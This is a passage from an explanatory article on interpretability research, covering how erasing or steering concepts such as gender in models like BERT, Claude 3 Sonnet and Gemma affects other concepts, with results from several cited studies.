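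For the *Bias in Bios* test, *LEACE* erased gender from the final layer of BERT. Afterward, logistic regression could predict gender no better than chance. Accuracy in predicting profession fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%, and the average gap between women and men fell from 0.198 to 0.084. The correlation between a profession's gap and its share of women fell from 0.867 to 0.392.

The loss of two percentage points is much smaller than in the toy model, where the only two professions are almost completely segregated by gender. The 28 professions here differ in many ways unrelated to gender, and most of those differences remain.

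However, retraining the profession classifier on the erased activations undid about two thirds of the improvement in fairness. The gap rose to 0.158, while accuracy rose to 78.1%. The new classifier may have used gender differences within professions, like those among the nurses above.

RLACE gave an even weaker result on a version of BERT fine-tuned to predict professions. Erasure reduced gender-prediction accuracy from 96.9% to 54.6%, but the correlation between the gap and the share of women fell only from 0.810 to 0.794. Ravfogel and colleagues concluded that the connection between how predictable gender is and how fair a classifier is "is not clear cut". An employer who erases gender from a model would therefore still have to test whether the hiring decisions are fair.

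When removing a concept damages others, interpretability researchers can draw wrong conclusions about what a model uses. Earlier researchers used INLP to try to remove part of speech (noun, verb and so on) from BERT, one layer at a time, to find where the model relies on it. After 20 rounds, INLP had removed 360 dimensions without erasing the concept, and its effect on word prediction was largest at layer 6. LEACE removed 17 dimensions, and its effect was largest at layer 11. Because INLP deleted so much else, the earlier result is probably weak evidence of where BERT relies on part of speech.

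Because LEACE removes so little, researchers can apply it at every layer in order, fitting each eraser to activations already changed by the earlier ones. In LLaMA-7B, doing this for part of speech raised the prediction error from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text. Erasing the same number of random dimensions left the error at 0.69, so the model evidently relies on part of speech. An older erasure method, which ignores correlations between the entries of the activations, raised the error to 3.24, so using it would have greatly exaggerated that reliance. Even LEACE's figure may include some damage to correlated concepts, for the same reason that profession is damaged in the toy model.

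### Trying to keep profession

Experiments with tweets show how the cost grows with the correlation. In the INLP study, Ravfogel and colleagues trained a classifier to tell happy tweets from sad ones, and tried to remove whether the writer used African American or Standard American English. They varied how strongly dialect and sentiment went together:

| Share of happy tweets in African American English | Sentiment accuracy before and after | Gap between dialects before and after |
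|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.76 → 0.75 | 0.19 → 0.16 |
| 60% | 0.78 → 0.74 | 0.29 → 0.22 |
| 70% | 0.81 → 0.66 | 0.38 → 0.24 |
| 80% | 0.84 → 0.67 | 0.45 → 0.15 |

Some of the lost accuracy is expected, because the score of 0.84 probably includes some correct guesses based on dialect, which the removal should prevent. But a classifier that only stopped using dialect should still reach about 0.76, the score when dialect and the label are unrelated, and this one reached only 0.67.

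One way to protect profession is to look for gender only among people who share a profession. Ravfogel and colleagues did something similar by training each INLP classifier on one randomly chosen class, such as nurses. In the toy model, the only systematic difference between female and male nurses is 2u, so a difference in means computed among nurses finds u exactly. Fitting LEACE to a sample with equal numbers of all four kinds of people also finds u exactly. Removing u leaves profession intact, but the guarantee holds only for the balanced sample. In the original population, gender can again be guessed correctly 90% of the time.

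Haghighatkhah and colleagues describe an alternative by Dev and colleagues that rotates part of the space until the gender and occupation subspaces are perpendicular. Since it deletes no dimension, it should preserve more information than a projection. But gender remains in the activations, and the method removes its overlap only with the one attribute the researcher has named. It would change nothing in the toy model, where u and v are already perpendicular.

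One could also keep the full linear erasure and require that the activations' covariance with profession not change. In the toy model, this means stretching the surviving reading and pointing it along 0.8u + v. The added condition helps when a profession classifier can't be retrained. Suppose that classifier reads along v, where nurses and surgeons were originally 2 units apart on average. LEACE would reduce the gap to 0.63, and the added condition would restore it to 2. However, stretching the reading also stretches its noise, so its correlation with profession is still 0.50. The mean squared movement of the activations also rises from 1.8 to 6.6.

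The best compromise depends on the purpose. To find out whether a model uses its representation of gender, a researcher should remove u and leave profession alone, because removing profession too could itself change the model's behaviour. But removing u isn't enough if a system's average scores must be the same for women and men.

### Inside and outside a concept's subspace

Most erasure studies check what is left after a subspace has gone, and most probing studies check what can be read inside it. Naowarat, Tang and Goldwater (2026), in *A framework for analyzing concept representations in neural models*, do both, for the target concept and for a second one. This gives four measures, here with gender as the target and profession as the second concept:

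- **Retention** is the accuracy of a gender probe inside the gender subspace. It should be high.
- **Leakage** is the accuracy of a gender probe on what is left outside. It should be low.
- **Purity** is the error rate of a profession probe inside the gender subspace. It should be high.
- **Interference** is the error rate of a profession probe outside it, after the erasure of gender. It should be low.

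Naowarat and colleagues estimated the subspaces from one part of *Bias in Bios*, trained the probes on another and tested them on a third. For BERT, two of their estimation methods gave these results, in per cent:

| Subspace | Estimated with | Retention | Leakage | Purity | Interference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | Logistic regression | 99.3 | 98.7 | 70.0 | 25.5 |
| Gender | LEACE | 99.3 | 58.6 | 70.0 | 26.5 |
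| Profession | Logistic regression | 77.7 | 63.8 | 13.5 | 0.8 |
| Profession | LEACE | 76.0 | 30.0 | 26.6 | 15.1 |

The two gender subspaces retain gender equally well, but gender remains almost perfectly readable after removing one but not the other. High retention therefore doesn't identify a unique gender subspace. Studies that used a probe to find a subspace and then described its shape or its angle to another concept may have described only one of several candidates.

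Disentanglement isn't symmetric. Erasing gender with LEACE raises the error in predicting profession from 25.3% to only 26.5%, but erasing profession raises the error in predicting gender from 0.9% to 15.1%. Naowarat and colleagues attribute this to gender taking up one dimension, while profession, with its 28 classes, takes up many more. A researcher who tested only the removal of gender would miss the overlap.

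LEACE's profession subspace contains less information about gender than a random subspace of similar size. Gender can be predicted with an error of 26.6% from the profession subspace and 4.6% from the random one, compared with 46.5% for a constant guess. BERT spreads information about gender so widely that almost any few dozen dimensions reveal it, so the purity scores for profession should be compared with a random subspace as well as a constant guess.

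LEACE's guarantee covers only the data used to fit it. On new biographies, its leakage for gender was 58.6%, compared with 53.5% for a constant guess. In a version of BERT fine-tuned on professions, leakage rose to 68.5%. A company that fits an eraser on last year's applicants should therefore expect some gender information to remain in this year's data.

Speech sounds ("phones") and speaker identity are more cleanly separated in HuBERT, a model that learns from recorded speech. Its activations carry information about both, but erasing phones with LEACE raised the speaker error only from 20.1% to 21.2%, and erasing speakers raised the phone error from 12.2% to 12.5%. Each concept was also hard to decode from the other's subspace.

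But LEACE did not find all the speaker information. After LEACE had learned from 40 speakers, a probe could still identify the speaker in 54.4% of the test data from 40 other speakers, compared with 2.7% for a constant guess. Learning from 1,172 speakers and erasing 500 of the 768 dimensions reduced the probe's accuracy to 6.9%, and the phone error rose only to 17.1%. Erasing 700 dimensions reduced the accuracy to 3.7% but raised the phone error to 36.6%. Gender is a much easier target than speaker identity because it has two values and both appear in every sample, while each new speaker may differ in a direction that the sample didn't cover.

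### Non-linear classifiers

All of these methods leave information that nonlinear classifiers can use. A small neural network recovered gender from GloVe word embeddings with 85.0% accuracy after INLP, 81.6% after the removal of the difference in means, and more than 90% after RLACE.

In the toy model, such a classifier can use the pattern in the table of readings after erasure, where small positive values mostly belong to women and large positive values to men, and the reverse holds for negative values. A rule with three boundaries, at about −1.2, 0 and 1.2, identifies gender correctly 71% of the time. If the noise variance were 0.01 instead of 0.1, a similar rule would reach about 95%, although the averages for women and men would still be exactly equal.

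This matters more in the middle of a language model, where the later layers are non-linear and could in principle apply such a rule, than just before the final layer of a classifier, which is linear. Ravfogel and colleagues therefore advise using linear erasure only when a linear classifier comes next.

Non-linear erasure would have to make the whole distribution of activations, not only the average, the same for women and men. Attempts so far have had mixed results. Some researchers have used kernels, which are fixed non-linear measures of similarity between activations, but an eraser fitted with one kernel protects poorly against a classifier that uses another. Ravfogel and colleagues also fine-tuned BERT against an adversary, a second network trained to predict gender while BERT was trained to prevent it. By the end of training the adversary did little better than chance, but new classifiers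 recovered gender with more than 99% accuracy. *LEACE* conjectures that protecting against every possible classifier without harming the activations is intractable, unless the way the data arose is known in detail. In the worst case, a network could store gender in something like encrypted form.

Even a perfect non-linear eraser would face a harsher version of the dilemma. Suppose that the toy model has no noise and the eraser replaces each activation with one of several signals, each of which must be equally common among women and men. Only 10% of the men are nurses, so a signal reserved for nurses can go to at most 10% of the men, and therefore to at most 10% of the women. The same limit applies to a signal reserved for surgeons. The remaining 80% of each group, who are female nurses and male surgeons, must share a signal that carries no information about profession. A profession classifier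 would be right about the 20% of people with a signal specific to their profession and half of the rest, for a total accuracy of 60%, compared with 50% for random guessing.

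## Strengthening or weakening a concept and what else changes

Erasing gender information also removes some information about profession, because a person's profession is evidence of their gender. Steering gender doesn't have to affect profession. In the toy model, adding 2u to the activation for a male nurse produces the activation for a female nurse, however strongly gender and profession are correlated in the data. If steering gender also changes profession, the cause must be the vector the researcher adds, the angle between the model's own gender and profession directions, or the way later layers process the result.

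### Twenty-nine features in Claude 3 Sonnet

Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) is an early attempt to measure such changes in Claude 3 Sonnet, a model that is now several generations old. Anthropic had already found an SAE feature in the model that was active on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge, and strengthening it made the model talk about the bridge. In the later study, researchers steered 29 features related to social bias and political views and measured the effects on several sets of multiple-choice questions.

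Steering at strengths between −5 and 5 had little effect on the model's general knowledge, but accuracy fell sharply beyond that range, regardless of the feature. Within the range, many features had roughly the effects their labels suggested. Increasing the strength of a feature for opposition to abortion from −5 to 5 raised the share of anti-abortion answers by 50%, and the same change to a feature for left-wing ideologies lowered it by 47%.

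But changing the strength of one concept often affects others too. A feature labelled "gender bias awareness" raised the model's gender bias score by 10% and its age bias score by 13%, although the feature isn't necessarily active on text about age. The anti-abortion feature raised the share of anti-immigration answers by 21.6%, while a feature for concerns about immigration changed that share by only 3.9%.

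Anthropic suggests that correlations between the concepts may explain this. Many people who oppose abortion also oppose immigration, so the strengthened feature may have led the model to imitate such a person. But the change in immigration answers is a side effect, because the two concepts are causally separable: someone can hold either view without the other.

The labels may also have misled the researchers. An automated method had labelled each feature based on the texts on which it was active, so the labels describe what a feature detects, which may not match what the model does when someone strengthens it. For example, strengthening a feature that is active in discussions of gender bias could make the model more biased, less biased or just more likely to mention gender.

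The "neutrality and impartiality" and "multiple perspectives and balance" features both tended to lower bias scores in all nine categories of the test. At a strength of 5, the multiple perspectives feature lowered the age score by 17%, the disability score by 7% and the overall score by about 3%, without making the model less accurate on the same questions. The neutrality feature may have slightly reduced accuracy. These effects were at least as broad as those of the gender bias feature, but breadth was useful here because the aim was to reduce every kind of bias.

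Anthropic acknowledges that the measurements are noisy. The researchers took only ten answers per question, and the scores fluctuated even around a steering strength of zero. If a model is equally likely to choose either of two answers, ten samples will split 7 to 3 or more unevenly about a third of the time. Averaging over many questions reduces this noise, but small effects such as the 3.9% for immigration remain uncertain. The test also covered only 29 features out of millions.

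### Four concepts with known labels

In a test like Anthropic's, nobody knows how strongly the training data linked abortion with immigration, or whether each feature's label is right. Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, removed both uncertainties by generating their own sentences from a grammar. Each sentence has four labels:

- voice (active or passive)
- tense (present or past)
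- sentiment (positive, neutral or negative)
- domain (news, science, fantasy or other)

The researchers could make two values, such as positive sentiment and science, occur together more often by repeating sentences that had both. They used 382,459 sentences for training and another 1,007, without such correlations, for testing. They ran the sentences through two small language models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B, and trained probes and several kinds of SAE on the activations. One kind, the sparse shift autoencoder (SSAE), learns from the difference between two sentences' activations instead of from single activations.

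A common measure of how well features match known concepts is the mean correlation coefficient (MCC):

MCC = (1/n) · Σⱼ corr(fⱼ, zⱼ)

Here zⱼ is one of n concepts, and fⱼ is the activity of the feature that correlates best with it in the training data. The formula uses their correlation on the test sentences. An MCC of 1 means that every concept has a feature that correlates perfectly with it.

Probes had the highest MCC when the correlation in the training data was below about 0.9. Mueller and colleagues therefore recommend supervised methods to anyone who already knows which concepts to look for. The scores of probes and of SpADE, an SAE design, held steady up to a correlation of 0.5 and then declined. SSAEs' scores stayed level even when the two values always occurred together, as the theory behind SSAEs predicts.

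The toy model of gender and profession shows why probes might tolerate a moderate correlation. Its best linear probe for gender tilts towards profession by these angles:

| Correlation of gender and profession | Tilt of the gender probe |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3° |
| 0.8 | 10° |
| 0.9 | 17° |
| 1.0 | 45° |

The tilt stays small as long as profession varies within each gender. When the correlation between gender and profession is 0.5, 75% of the variation in profession remains within each gender, but at 0.9 only 19% does.

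The MCC considers only one feature per concept, so it can't explain a low score. Mueller and colleagues therefore added four scores from a framework called DCI-ES:

- **Disentanglement** is high if a feature helps to predict only one concept.
- **Completeness** is high if only one feature helps to predict a concept.
- **Informativeness** is the accuracy with which all the features together predict a concept.
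- **Explicitness** is high if a simple classifier is enough to make that prediction.

The first two come from a table of importances, in which Rᵢⱼ is the share of feature i in predicting concept j:

Dᵢ = 1 + Σⱼ Rᵢⱼ log Rᵢⱼ  (summing over concepts)

Cⱼ = 1 + Σᵢ Rᵢⱼ log Rᵢⱼ  (summing over features)

The shares in each sum add up to 1, and the base of the logarithm is the number of items in the sum, which keeps the scores between 0 and 1. With two concepts, gender and profession, a feature that matters only for gender has a disentanglement of 1. The score drops to 0.53 if 10% of the feature's importance is for profession, and to 0 if its importance is split evenly. A concept spread evenly over 10 of 1,000 features has a completeness of 0.67.

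Every kind of SAE scored high on disentanglement, informativeness and explicitness, but low on completeness. Most features responded to one concept, but each concept was spread over many features. Probe accuracy generally levelled off once the probe could use about ten features.

Mueller and colleagues expected that steering one feature might be too weak to change a concept, because the feature holds only part of that concept. They also expected steering it not to affect other concepts, because the feature responds to nothing else.

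### Steering one concept and measuring the others

To test this, Mueller and colleagues took the best-correlated feature for each concept value and set it to five times its highest activity in the training data. They used probes on the model's final layer to measure the change in the log-odds of every concept value. If Sᵢⱼ is the change in value j after steering the feature for value i, then

selectivity of feature i = |Sᵢᵢ| / Σⱼ |Sᵢⱼ|

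independence of value i = |Sᵢᵢ| / Σⱼ |Sⱼᵢ|

Selectivity is low if steering one feature changes many concepts, and independence is low if many features change one concept. The sums include only values of the other three concepts, so changes within a feature's own concept don't count against it. Such changes are expected, since making a sentence more scientific should make it less like news.

These are the average scores for three kinds of SAE:

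| SAE | Correlation in training data | Pythia-70M: independence | Pythia-70M: selectivity | Gemma-2-2B: independence | Gemma-2-2B: selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.1 | 0.32 | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| ReLU | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.23 | 0.29 |
| Top-K | 0.1 | 0.60 | 0.84 | 0.43 | 0.45 |
| Top-K | 0.9 | 0.49 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.67 |
| SSAE | 0.1 | 0.42 | 0.29 | 0.50 | 0.37 |
| SSAE | 0.9 | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.36 |

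Both expectations were wrong. Steering strengthened its target, but it also changed many unrelated concepts. Every average score was below 1, and a score of 1 would mean that the target changed as much as all the unrelated values combined.

The selectivity scores look worse than they are because each one divides the target's change by the summed changes in seven to nine unrelated values. A score of 0.25 to 0.84 means the target changed roughly two to seven times as much as the average unrelated value. Testing more concepts would lower the scores, so they can't be compared with scores from a test with a different number of concepts. Some individual features scored much higher, up to 1.29.

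Data correlation can't be the main cause of these side effects. When the correlation rose from 0.1 to 0.9, average selectivity fell in two of the six cases and rose in the other four.

One possible reason the high disentanglement scores didn't predict selective steering is that an SAE reads a concept along one direction and writes it along another, and MCC and DCI-ES test only the reading. In the toy model with overlapping directions, a feature that reads gender along u − 0.3v is perfectly disentangled. But if it writes along u, strengthening it still changes a later reading of profession along v.

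Feature absorption can have the same result. If a "nurse" feature has absorbed part of "female", strengthening it also strengthens "female", even if the feature is active only on nurses. Mueller and colleagues also cite a finding by Arad and colleagues that the features detecting a concept in the input are almost entirely different from those controlling it in the output. If so, well-separated detectors are little help in predicting the effects of steering.

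The study has limits. Its sentences are much less varied than ordinary text, and the steering was far stronger than any activity in the training data. Mueller and colleagues also measured the effects with probes rather than in text the models wrote.

### Disjoint features that aren't independent

Perhaps steering one concept changes another because their features interact. To check, Mueller and colleagues steered two features together and compared the result with the effects of steering each alone. They call two features disjoint if the effects simply add up:

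Δᵢ(features i and j) = Δᵢ(feature i) + Δᵢ(feature j)

Here Δᵢ is the change in the log-odds of concept value i. At strengths from 0.1 to 5 times the features' highest activity, the sum predicted the joint effect with an R² (the share of variation explained) between 0.98 and 1.00 in every reported case, even when the training data had a correlation of 0.9.

Additive steering effects don't prove that two concepts are separate. In the earlier example of downstream coupling, the directions for gender (u) and profession (v) are perpendicular, and later layers read profession along v + 0.5u. Adding 2u changes the reading by 1, adding 2v changes it by 2, and adding both changes it by 3. The effects add up exactly, even though steering gender changes profession. Effects on any linear reading add up this way, however much the concepts overlap.

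Disjointness fails when later layers respond to a combination of concepts. For example, the layer we imagined earlier computes whether a person's gender is unusual for their profession. A male surgeon is typical. Changing only the gender, or only the profession to nurse, makes the person unusual, but changing both gives a female nurse, who is typical again. If we added the two separate effects, we would expect a very unusual person, but the two changes together have no net effect on how unusual the person is.

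The near-perfect sums therefore mean only that the models responded to these features in a roughly linear way. Mueller and colleagues conclude that showing that two mechanisms' subspaces or circuits don't interact doesn't establish that the mechanisms are independent. Researchers have to change one mechanism and observe what the model does.

When effects are additive, a researcher who has measured a side effect could cancel it with a second vector. In the example, adding 2u − v changes gender and leaves the profession reading unchanged. The cancellation works only in layers that read profession along v + 0.5u. In a layer that reads profession along v alone, the nurse reading would fall.

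### Sixty-seven behaviours

Four concepts are too few to show how common side effects are. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (Ong, Sim and colleagues, 2026) measured 67 behaviours in Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B. The behaviours include empathy, humour, short answers, caution with numbers and strictness in refusing requests.

For each behaviour they computed a difference-in-means vector from about 50 pairs of prompts, one expressing the behaviour and the other suppressing it. Not all the vectors worked. In the three models, 52, 52 and 47 of them reliably changed their own behaviour, and the researchers steered only with these. They then measured the effect of each on all 67 behaviours:

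1. They gave the model 96 prompts, ranging from vague requests such as "Book me a flight" to borderline harmful questions.
2. They steered at five strengths, chosen so that the text stayed coherent, and collected four answers at each.
3. A larger model, Gemma-4-31B, scored every answer on every behaviour, in most cases from 1 to 4.
4. For each prompt they fitted a line relating the score to the steering strength, and averaged the slopes over the prompts.

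The average slope Mᵢⱼ shows how steering behaviour i changes behaviour j. Filling in the whole table took about 128,000 answers per model.

Between 33% and 50% of the pairs showed a statistically significant effect, an average of 22 to 33 side effects per steered behaviour. The median significant effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points on the four-point scale. The largest came from steering Gemma-3-4B to explain its policies more clearly, which raised its initiative score by 1.09 points. Steering some behaviours had far more side effects than steering others. In the same model, steering initiative changed 36 other behaviours, while steering the detection of harmful intent changed 9.

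Steering a model strongly in any direction might disturb it, so Ong and colleagues also steered along random directions. Even at 7.5 times the usual strength, this changed the scores by only about 0.007 points. The control was small, with six combinations and a single random seed, but these changes were so much smaller than the side effects that general disruption is unlikely to explain them.

A single pattern accounted for about 64% of the variation in the effects of steering. It ranges from terse responses to elaborate ones with more initiative, examples and step-by-step explanation. Many pairs of behaviours may therefore be linked only because steering either one makes the model elaborate more. However, about half of the significant effects were due more to other patterns.

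In unsteered answers, the strongest pattern explained only 9–10% of the variation, so the behaviours mostly vary separately until someone steers the model. Differences in answer length explained at most 19% of the variation in the effects, so elaboration isn't just writing more. Estimate contamination could be part of the cause, because prompts that encourage initiative or examples probably encourage fuller answers too, which would give the difference-in-means vectors a shared "elaborate" component.

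### Why similarity between directions is a poor guide

Ong and colleagues found that comparing steering vectors is a poor way to predict side effects, because two vectors with a cosine near zero may still affect each other's behaviours.

The side effect of one concept on another can depend on which one is steered. In Gemma-3-4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs with a significant effect in both directions, 18–26% had effects with opposite signs. Most of these reversals appeared again when the researchers retested them, including all 39 in Gemma-3-4B.

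If strengthening concept a also strengthens b, but strengthening b weakens a, no symmetric measure of similarity can predict the sign of both effects. The cosine between a and b is the same in either order, so it gives the same prediction for both effects, and at least one prediction has the wrong sign. The same is true of the causal inner product.

The difference between reading and writing shows how the asymmetry can arise. Let u be the steering vector for thoroughness and v the one for disclosing uncertainty, perpendicular and of length 1. Suppose later layers read thoroughness along u − 0.3v and uncertainty along v + 0.4u. Then

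- adding u raises the reading for uncertainty by 0.4
- adding v lowers the reading for thoroughness by 0.3

The cosine between u and v is zero, so a researcher who relied on it would expect no side effect in either direction.

Ong and colleagues fitted a line relating cosine similarity to the measured side effects, then used it to predict the effects for a behaviour they had left out. Ordinary cosine similarity explained at most 19% of the variation, and only 1% in Gemma-3-12B. The best of several adjusted versions reached 23%, but the best version differed between models, and a researcher could identify it only by measuring the side effects first.

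Asymmetry alone doesn't explain such a poor result. In at least 74% of the pairs where each concept affected the other, both effects had the same sign, which a good symmetric measure could have predicted. Cosine similarity missed many of these effects too, because it compares two steering vectors without accounting for how later layers process them.

Steering a model towards a harmless goal, such as a certain style, can weaken its refusals of harmful requests. Ong and colleagues cite several studies that found this, including the *SteeringSafety* benchmark. A common precaution is to check that a new steering vector has a low cosine similarity with the refusal vector. But in all three models, the correlation between this similarity and the measured effect on refusal was slightly negative and compatible with zero. A low cosine similarity is therefore not evidence that a vector is safe to use.

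### Forecasting side effects before steering

A better forecast needs to treat the steered behaviour and the affected one differently. Ong and colleagues built one from 1,288 to 2,039 unsteered answers per model. For each behaviour j they trained a probe rⱼ to predict its score from the activations four or five layers after the point of steering. They also fitted a matrix W that predicts these later activations from the earlier ones. The forecast is

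predicted Mᵢⱼ = (W·vᵢ) · rⱼ

W maps the steering vector vᵢ to the later layer, and the dot product measures how far it moves the reading for behaviour j. Swapping i and j gives a different number, so the forecast can be positive for the effect of i on j and negative for the effect of j on i.

They tested it on behaviours whose effects they had kept out of the tuning. For each steered behaviour, they ranked the affected behaviours by predicted effect and compared this with the measured ranking. A rank correlation of 1 would be a perfect match:

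| Forecast based on | Gemma-3-4B | Gemma-3-12B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine between steering vectors | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.28 |
| Best-known adjusted cosine ("whitened") | 0.24 | 0.27 | 0.25 |
| Steering vector and probe, without W | 0.29 | 0.34 | 0.25 |
| Steering vector, W and probe | 0.35 | 0.39 | 0.35 |
| Measured effects of the most similar behaviour | 0.47 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Limit set by measurement noise | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.91 |

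The full forecast is better than the cosine but far from the limit. Copying the effects of the most similar behaviour works better still, but someone must already have steered that behaviour and measured the results.

Ong and colleagues also tested whether the forecast predicts the sign of each effect correctly. Among the tenth of effects it predicted to be largest, the sign was correct for 68–78%, compared with 50–58% for always guessing the more common sign. But the ordinary cosine was correct for 66–75% of its own top tenth, and the difference between the two methods was not statistically significant in any model. The forecast's clearer advantage is that it also covers behaviours for which no working steering vector exists.

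That top tenth also contained only about a fifth of the effects that turned out to be largest, though the forecast predicted the correct sign for at least 90% of those.

The size of an effect depends more on which behaviour is affected than on which one is steered. The affected behaviour explained 34–49% of the variation in size, while the steered behaviour explained 5–15%. Some behaviours change no matter which one the researcher steers. A simple list of these identified the largest side effects better than the forecast did, so a developer could start by checking those behaviours after every edit.

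All of these results rely on scores from a language model. A model from a different company gave very similar rankings, but the evidence from human ratings is weaker. One of the researchers rated examples of 15 behaviours without seeing the model's scores, and the two sets of ratings agreed closely enough to meet the study's own standard for only four behaviours.

Duan (2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, made similar forecasts for 300 individual SAE features in each of four models. One outcome was stability, meaning how consistently a feature changes the model's next-word predictions across contexts. The other was collateral, the number of SAE features in a later layer that change noticeably, relative to the size of the effect on those predictions.

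Statistics measured before steering, such as how close a feature's direction is to those of other features, predicted both outcomes better than the feature's frequency did. In GPT-2-small, steering features whose directions were closer to others tended to cause more side effects, which is consistent with geometric overlap being one source of them. But in the other models, different statistics were the best predictors.

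Duan then picked features that the forecast rated as clean or messy and steered them in new contexts. In GPT-2-small, the clean features were more stable and caused less collateral. In Pythia-70M, they were more stable but did not cause less collateral. In Llama-3.1-8B, they were about as stable as the messy ones but caused about a quarter less collateral. In Gemma-2-2B, they caused slightly less collateral, though this may partly reflect differences in the strength of the effects. A developer would therefore have to fit and check such a forecast for each model and SAE. Collateral among features is only a proxy for changes that a user would notice.

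### Steering along a contaminated gender vector

None of these experiments steered gender and measured profession, but the toy model shows the side effect to look for. Adding the contaminated vector from earlier, 2u + 1.6v, to every activation moves them all towards "nurse" as well as "female", so the side effect is easy to notice.

Cyberey and colleagues' scaled correction should leave neutral sentences almost unchanged. But if it removes the component along this contaminated vector, the result for each person depends on their profession. Ignoring noise, these are the values before and after:

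| Person | Gender | Profession |
|---|---|---|
| Female nurse | 1 → −0.10 | 1 → 0.12 |
| Female surgeon | 1 → 0.88 | −1 → −1.10 |
| Male surgeon | −1 → 0.10 | −1 → −0.12 |
| Male nurse | −1 → −0.88 | 1 → 1.10 |

The edit removes gender and nearly all of the profession from the representations of female nurses and male surgeons. Those of female surgeons and male nurses keep most of both and become slightly more typical of their profession. The average gender value is now zero for women and for men, so a researcher who looked only at averages would conclude that the edit had worked.

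A test of gender steering should therefore report results for each of the four groups separately. It should also steer profession and measure gender, because the effects in the two directions can differ, as they did when researchers erased each concept from BERT.

### Prompts have side effects too

Prompt instructions, the usual alternative to steering, can also change more of a model's behaviour than intended. In a preliminary experiment with questions about abortion and immigration, Anthropic found that prompting was about as sensitive and as specific as feature steering. The company calls this evidence limited, but if it holds up, steering's side effects are no reason to prefer prompting.

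The objection is weaker when researchers steer a model to learn what a representation does. Suppose that strengthening a gender feature makes a model recommend fewer candidates for a job. If the edit also changed how the model represented the candidates' competence, the researchers can't attribute the result to gender, even if a prompt would have been just as imprecise.

Prompts and steering vectors may also share some side effects, since researchers often compute the vectors from pairs of prompts. Other changes that a prompt regularly causes can end up in the vector, such as fuller answers when the prompt asks for initiative. A fair comparison would use the same prompts both as instructions and to compute a vector. Researchers would adjust the steering strength until both methods changed the target behaviour equally, then compare the effects on other behaviours. Otherwise, the method with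 the weaker effect on the target could look more selective because it changes everything less.

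## Finding representations that can be changed separately

Steering with ready-made vectors or SAE features usually changes more than researchers intend. Several groups have therefore looked for representations in which one concept can change while the others stay the same. In theory, however, unlabeled data alone cannot determine which representation separates the concepts.

### Why unlabelled data are not enough

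Goyal, Daumé and colleagues write in *Causal Differentiating Concepts* that fully unsupervised learning is limited because it has infinitely many correct solutions, a result they credit to Hyvärinen and Pajunen (1999) and Locatello and colleagues (2019). A solution is "correct" here if it explains the data as well as any other, even if it mixes concepts a person would want to keep separate.

The toy model shows how this can happen. Let a third number, t, be +1 if a person's gender and profession match the usual pattern and −1 if they don't:

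| Person | Gender g | Profession p | Match t |
|---|---|---|---|
| Female nurse | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Female surgeon | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| Male surgeon | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| Male nurse | −1 | 1 | −1 |

Gender and match identify all four kinds of people just as well as gender and profession do, because p = g·t. For any network that generates biographies from g and p, there is another that generates the same biographies from g and t. But if we change g from −1 to +1 for a male surgeon and keep the other number fixed, the first network generates a biography of a female surgeon and the second generates one of a female nurse.

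In the toy model, choosing numbers for their statistical independence would give the wrong pair. Profession has a correlation of 0.8 with gender, whereas t is independent of gender because 90% of the women and 90% of the men match the pattern.

Extra information can remove the obstacle. Goyal and colleagues list labels, paired examples and assumptions about how the data arise as useful kinds, and *Superposition Without Interference?* (Miller, Draye and Schölkopf, 2026) adds data from interventions. For example, take a male surgeon's biography and a copy rewritten for a woman. The two differ in one number if we describe people by gender and profession, but in both numbers if we use gender and match. A method that selects the description with the fewest changes will therefore choose gender and profession. Assuming that activations are sums of concept vectors leads to the same choice, because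 g·u + p·v is such a sum and g·u + g·t·v is not.

Goyal and colleagues get this kind of information from a model's behaviour. In their running example, a model predicts from a biography whether the person earns a six-figure salary. Its prediction depends on the occupation, and for middle-income occupations also on gender. That gives four classes of behaviour: high-income people, middle-income men, middle-income women and low-income people. Getting from middle-income men to middle-income women requires changing only gender, and getting from either group to the high-income class requires changing only occupation. Their method compresses activations into two numbers that must predict the class, and requires some examples from different classes to differ in only one number.

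Goyal and colleagues tested it on *Bias in Bios* with activations from Llama-3.1-8B and simulated answers. The two numbers had a disentanglement score of 0.86, compared with 0.05 without the one-number requirement. The two features of a public SAE that best predicted the class scored at most 0.49 in any layer. When they used the true labels to pick the best feature for each concept, the SAE still reached only 0.76.

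The comparison favours their method, because the SAEs were not designed to predict these classes and the simulated answers were constructed to satisfy the method's main assumption. They measured only how well the two numbers match gender and occupation, and left steering to future work.

### Swapping one attribute of a city

A representation that reads as separate may still not change separately, as the steering experiments with SAE features showed. An interchange intervention tests this by copying part of one activation into another. Suppose a researcher has a candidate subspace for a city's country and wants to know whether it also contains the city's language:

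1. Run the model on "Tokyo is a large city" and record the activation at "Tokyo".
2. Run it on a prompt that asks which country Paris is in. At "Paris", replace the part of the activation inside the candidate subspace with the same part from "Tokyo".
3. Check whether the model now answers "Japan".
4. Make the same replacement in "People in Paris speak", and check whether the model still answers "French".

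If P keeps only the part of a vector that lies in the candidate subspace, the edited activation is

h′ = h(Paris) + P·(h(Tokyo) − h(Paris))

If step 4 gives "Japanese", the subspace contains information about language as well as country. Unlike steering, this test doesn't require choosing a strength, because the new value comes from a real input. However, combining Tokyo's country with everything else about Paris may still create an activation unlike any the model normally produces.

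Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *RAVEL*, turned this test into a benchmark with five types of entity:

| Entity type | Number | Attributes |
|---|---|---|
| Cities | 3,552 | Country, language, latitude, longitude, time zone, continent |
| Nobel laureates | 928 | Award year, birth year, country of birth, field, gender |
| Verbs | 986 | Definition, past tense, pronunciation, singular form |
| Physical objects | 563 | Biological category, colour, size, texture |
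| Occupations | 799 | Duty, gender bias, industry, work location |

For each attribute, a method selects part of the activation to swap and gets two scores. The cause score is the share of prompts about that attribute for which the answer changes to the new entity's value. The isolate score is the share of prompts about other attributes for which the answer stays the same, averaged over those attributes. The overall score is the average of the two.

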